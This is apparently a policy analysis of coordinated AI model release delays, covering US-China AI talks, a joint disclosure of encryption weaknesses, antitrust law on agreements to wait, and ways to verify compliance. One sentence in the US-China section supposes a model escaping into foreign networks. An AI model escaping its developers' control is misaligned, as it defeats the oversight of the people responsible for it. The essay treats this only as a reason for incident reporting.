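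This seems right about development speed, but the accord might still delay some releases. A board committee that receives a bad audit may hesitate to approve a launch, if only because its members fear lawsuits. Gan's model has no release dates and doesn't measure how well audits work, so we can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,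 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side in the first talks, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

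Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

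None of these announcements contains a rule about when, or to whom, a developer may release a model. An incident channel is one way to share findings, and exchanging best practices is a step towards common tests. Both are useful even if the governments distrust each other. If an American model escaped into Chinese networks, for example, both governments would want the warning to arrive quickly. Trump's announcement also weakens one objection to coordination, because he had previously treated guardrails as helping China.

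### Whether the encryption warning was coordinated

Security researchers who find a flaw often tell the people who can repair it before they tell the public, and agree with them on a publication date. This is called coordinated disclosure. American AI companies did something similar with encryption in late 2026, but their first announcements were confusing.

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies said that day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies publicly supported the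 call to move faster.

There were two separate sets of discoveries, but a reader could easily have concluded that the government was telling everyone to adopt the encryption that Anthropic had just attacked. On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in older encryption, and that these weaknesses don't affect the new standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's paper. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the statement as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaotic announcements of the previous days, when cryptocurrency prices plunged.

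The disclosure was partly coordinated. The companies made their discoveries independently, reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. By 5 December they were also coordinating with each other, but it isn't clear how much they had done so before Wednesday. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA spoke of several companies without naming them, so others may have been involved.

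The case shows that two fierce rivals can keep a dangerous discovery quiet and then explain it together, but it is weak evidence of whether they would delay a product together. Neither company was selling the attack, so they gave up much less by staying silent than they would by postponing a launch. They also shared an interest in repairs, since both are hurrying to replace the encryption in their own systems. Their secrecy protects the public only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and the joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

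### When an agreement to wait breaks competition law

Competing companies can't freely agree to keep products off the market, even for a good cause. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without weighing the benefits. These usually include agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a court might see an agreement to delay model releases that way.

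Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the developers come to pause:

| How developers come to pause | Legal risk in the United States |
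|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High, because it looks like a restriction of output |
| Each signs with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
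| A law requires them to pause | None |

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone a training run should therefore be lawful if the company made it alone. A public offer to wait if rivals wait is riskier, because a court could treat the offer and a matching reply as an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting agreement might be unlawful.

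A waiting agreement may also make it easier for companies to collude on other things, even before anyone waits. Members have to know roughly when the others will finish their models, so they may exchange planned launch dates, which are commercially sensitive. They could instead give the dates to an auditor, who would tell each member only when its own wait ended. A law firm that Gan cites says even the White House Accord may raise similar problems, because it has competitors meeting regularly to set standards.

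Felstead expects that most joint safety work by developers, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would hold up in court, but legal uncertainty may be enough to discourage it. State attorneys general and private companies can bring antitrust suits, as can the federal government, and a successful plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses.

Felstead's most direct remedy for letting developers agree to delay a release is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a joint delay. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time, and follow a transparent process that others can review.

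Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about dangerous models from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a jailbreak. The bill covers only "information or assistance", so it probably would not protect a promise to delay a release.

Regulators could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that presume safety work is lawful. The old guidelines presumed research ventures lawful if they faced at least three independent rivals. That condition would not suit an agreement to delay release, which works best when hardly any rivals remain outside it. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*,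 in which the department states whether it intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop a private lawsuit, and the department could change its position.

Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and may give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. This might be faster than passing a new law, because the administration already negotiates individual launches. It would also give the president considerable influence over the terms, which might reasonably worry a developer that has a poor relationship with the White House.

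Courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements among developers to delay releases. Companies that restrict output nearly always cite quality or safety, and an agreement among the leading developers could both reduce danger and keep out newcomers. A law that requires every developer to wait carries less legal risk for them, and it lets people who don't profit from the wait decide how long it lasts.

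### What rivals and outsiders can check

Public launches are visible to everyone, so if a developer breaks an agreement to delay release by opening its model to all customers or publishing the weights, its rivals will know within hours and can launch their own models before they lose much. This makes a waiting period easier to enforce than a limit on the speed of development, which requires inspectors to know what is happening inside data centres.

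A developer that wanted to cheat would do so quietly. It could let paying customers in as "testers", or release the new model under an old product's name and describe it as an update. An auditor with the user records could check the testers with fairly little effort. If 5 per cent of the accounts using a model belong to unapproved customers, a random sample of 60 accounts will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. But this only works if the records are complete. If the developer serves its favoured customers from machines the auditor doesn't know about, checking more accounts won't help.

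Developers could also easily manipulate when the wait starts, because only they know when a model is finished. A developer could declare its model finished early and complete the training during the wait. Members could prevent this by giving the auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale four months later. Honest developers also change the weights to fix faults found in testing, so somebody would have to decide which changes restart the wait.

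Internal use is even harder to observe, and a waiting agreement might not forbid it. Employees could use the finished model to write code for its successor while the public waited. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a longer delay between finishing and launching a model makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's restraint. Embedded evaluators could report how the company uses its unreleased models if they can see the records and are free to tell the other members.

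Countries can most easily check each other's compliance with rules about public releases. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their best laboratories. But if they agreed that nobody should publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, each could check for violations without inspections, by monitoring the main download sites and testing the models that appeared there. The weakness is that they would first have proof of a violation when anyone could already download the model.

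### Three developers wait and a fourth doesn't

In an example with invented numbers, developer A finishes a model today, B finishes an equally good one in a month, and C does so in two months. The three have agreed that each will wait four months after finishing its model before releasing it. Developer D, which hasn't joined the agreement, finishes an equally good model in three months and releases it immediately. Customers spend 120 a month on models of this quality, divided equally among the developers that have one on sale.

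| Sales over a year | Nobody waits | A, B and C wait | All four wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 280 | 370 |
| B | 370 | 220 | 250 |
| C | 310 | 180 | 190 |
| D | 270 | 400 | 150 |
| First public launch | Today | After 3 months | After 4 months |

D earns 130 more when the others wait than when nobody does, and it would lose 250 by joining them. Its refusal shortens the public's protection by only one month, but it nearly doubles what the wait costs A, from 120 to 210. A will stay in the agreement only if it expects the wait to spare it at least 210 in harm. The agreement could collapse for commercial reasons even while it still gave the public most of the intended protection.

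If D needed eight months to finish its model, it would gain nothing from the agreement. A, B and C would each lose 160, and the public would have the full four months. A typical open-weight developer, four to seven months behind, falls between the two cases. It wouldn't launch before A, but it might launch before B or C.

The members could add a clause letting them launch as soon as an outsider offers an equal model. All four models would then go on sale after three months, and each developer would earn 270 over the rest of the year, so D would no longer profit from the others' restraint. B and C would earn more than if they had kept waiting, but A would earn slightly less because it would lose its head start over them. The clause would also cut C's testing to a single month, a weakness it shares with other rules that depend on what rivals do.

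Governments could instead forbid D from selling its model until it had also waited four months. If every country with customers did this, sales would match the last column of the table. But if D published its weights after three months, the ban would come too late, because people could already run the model without buying anything from D.
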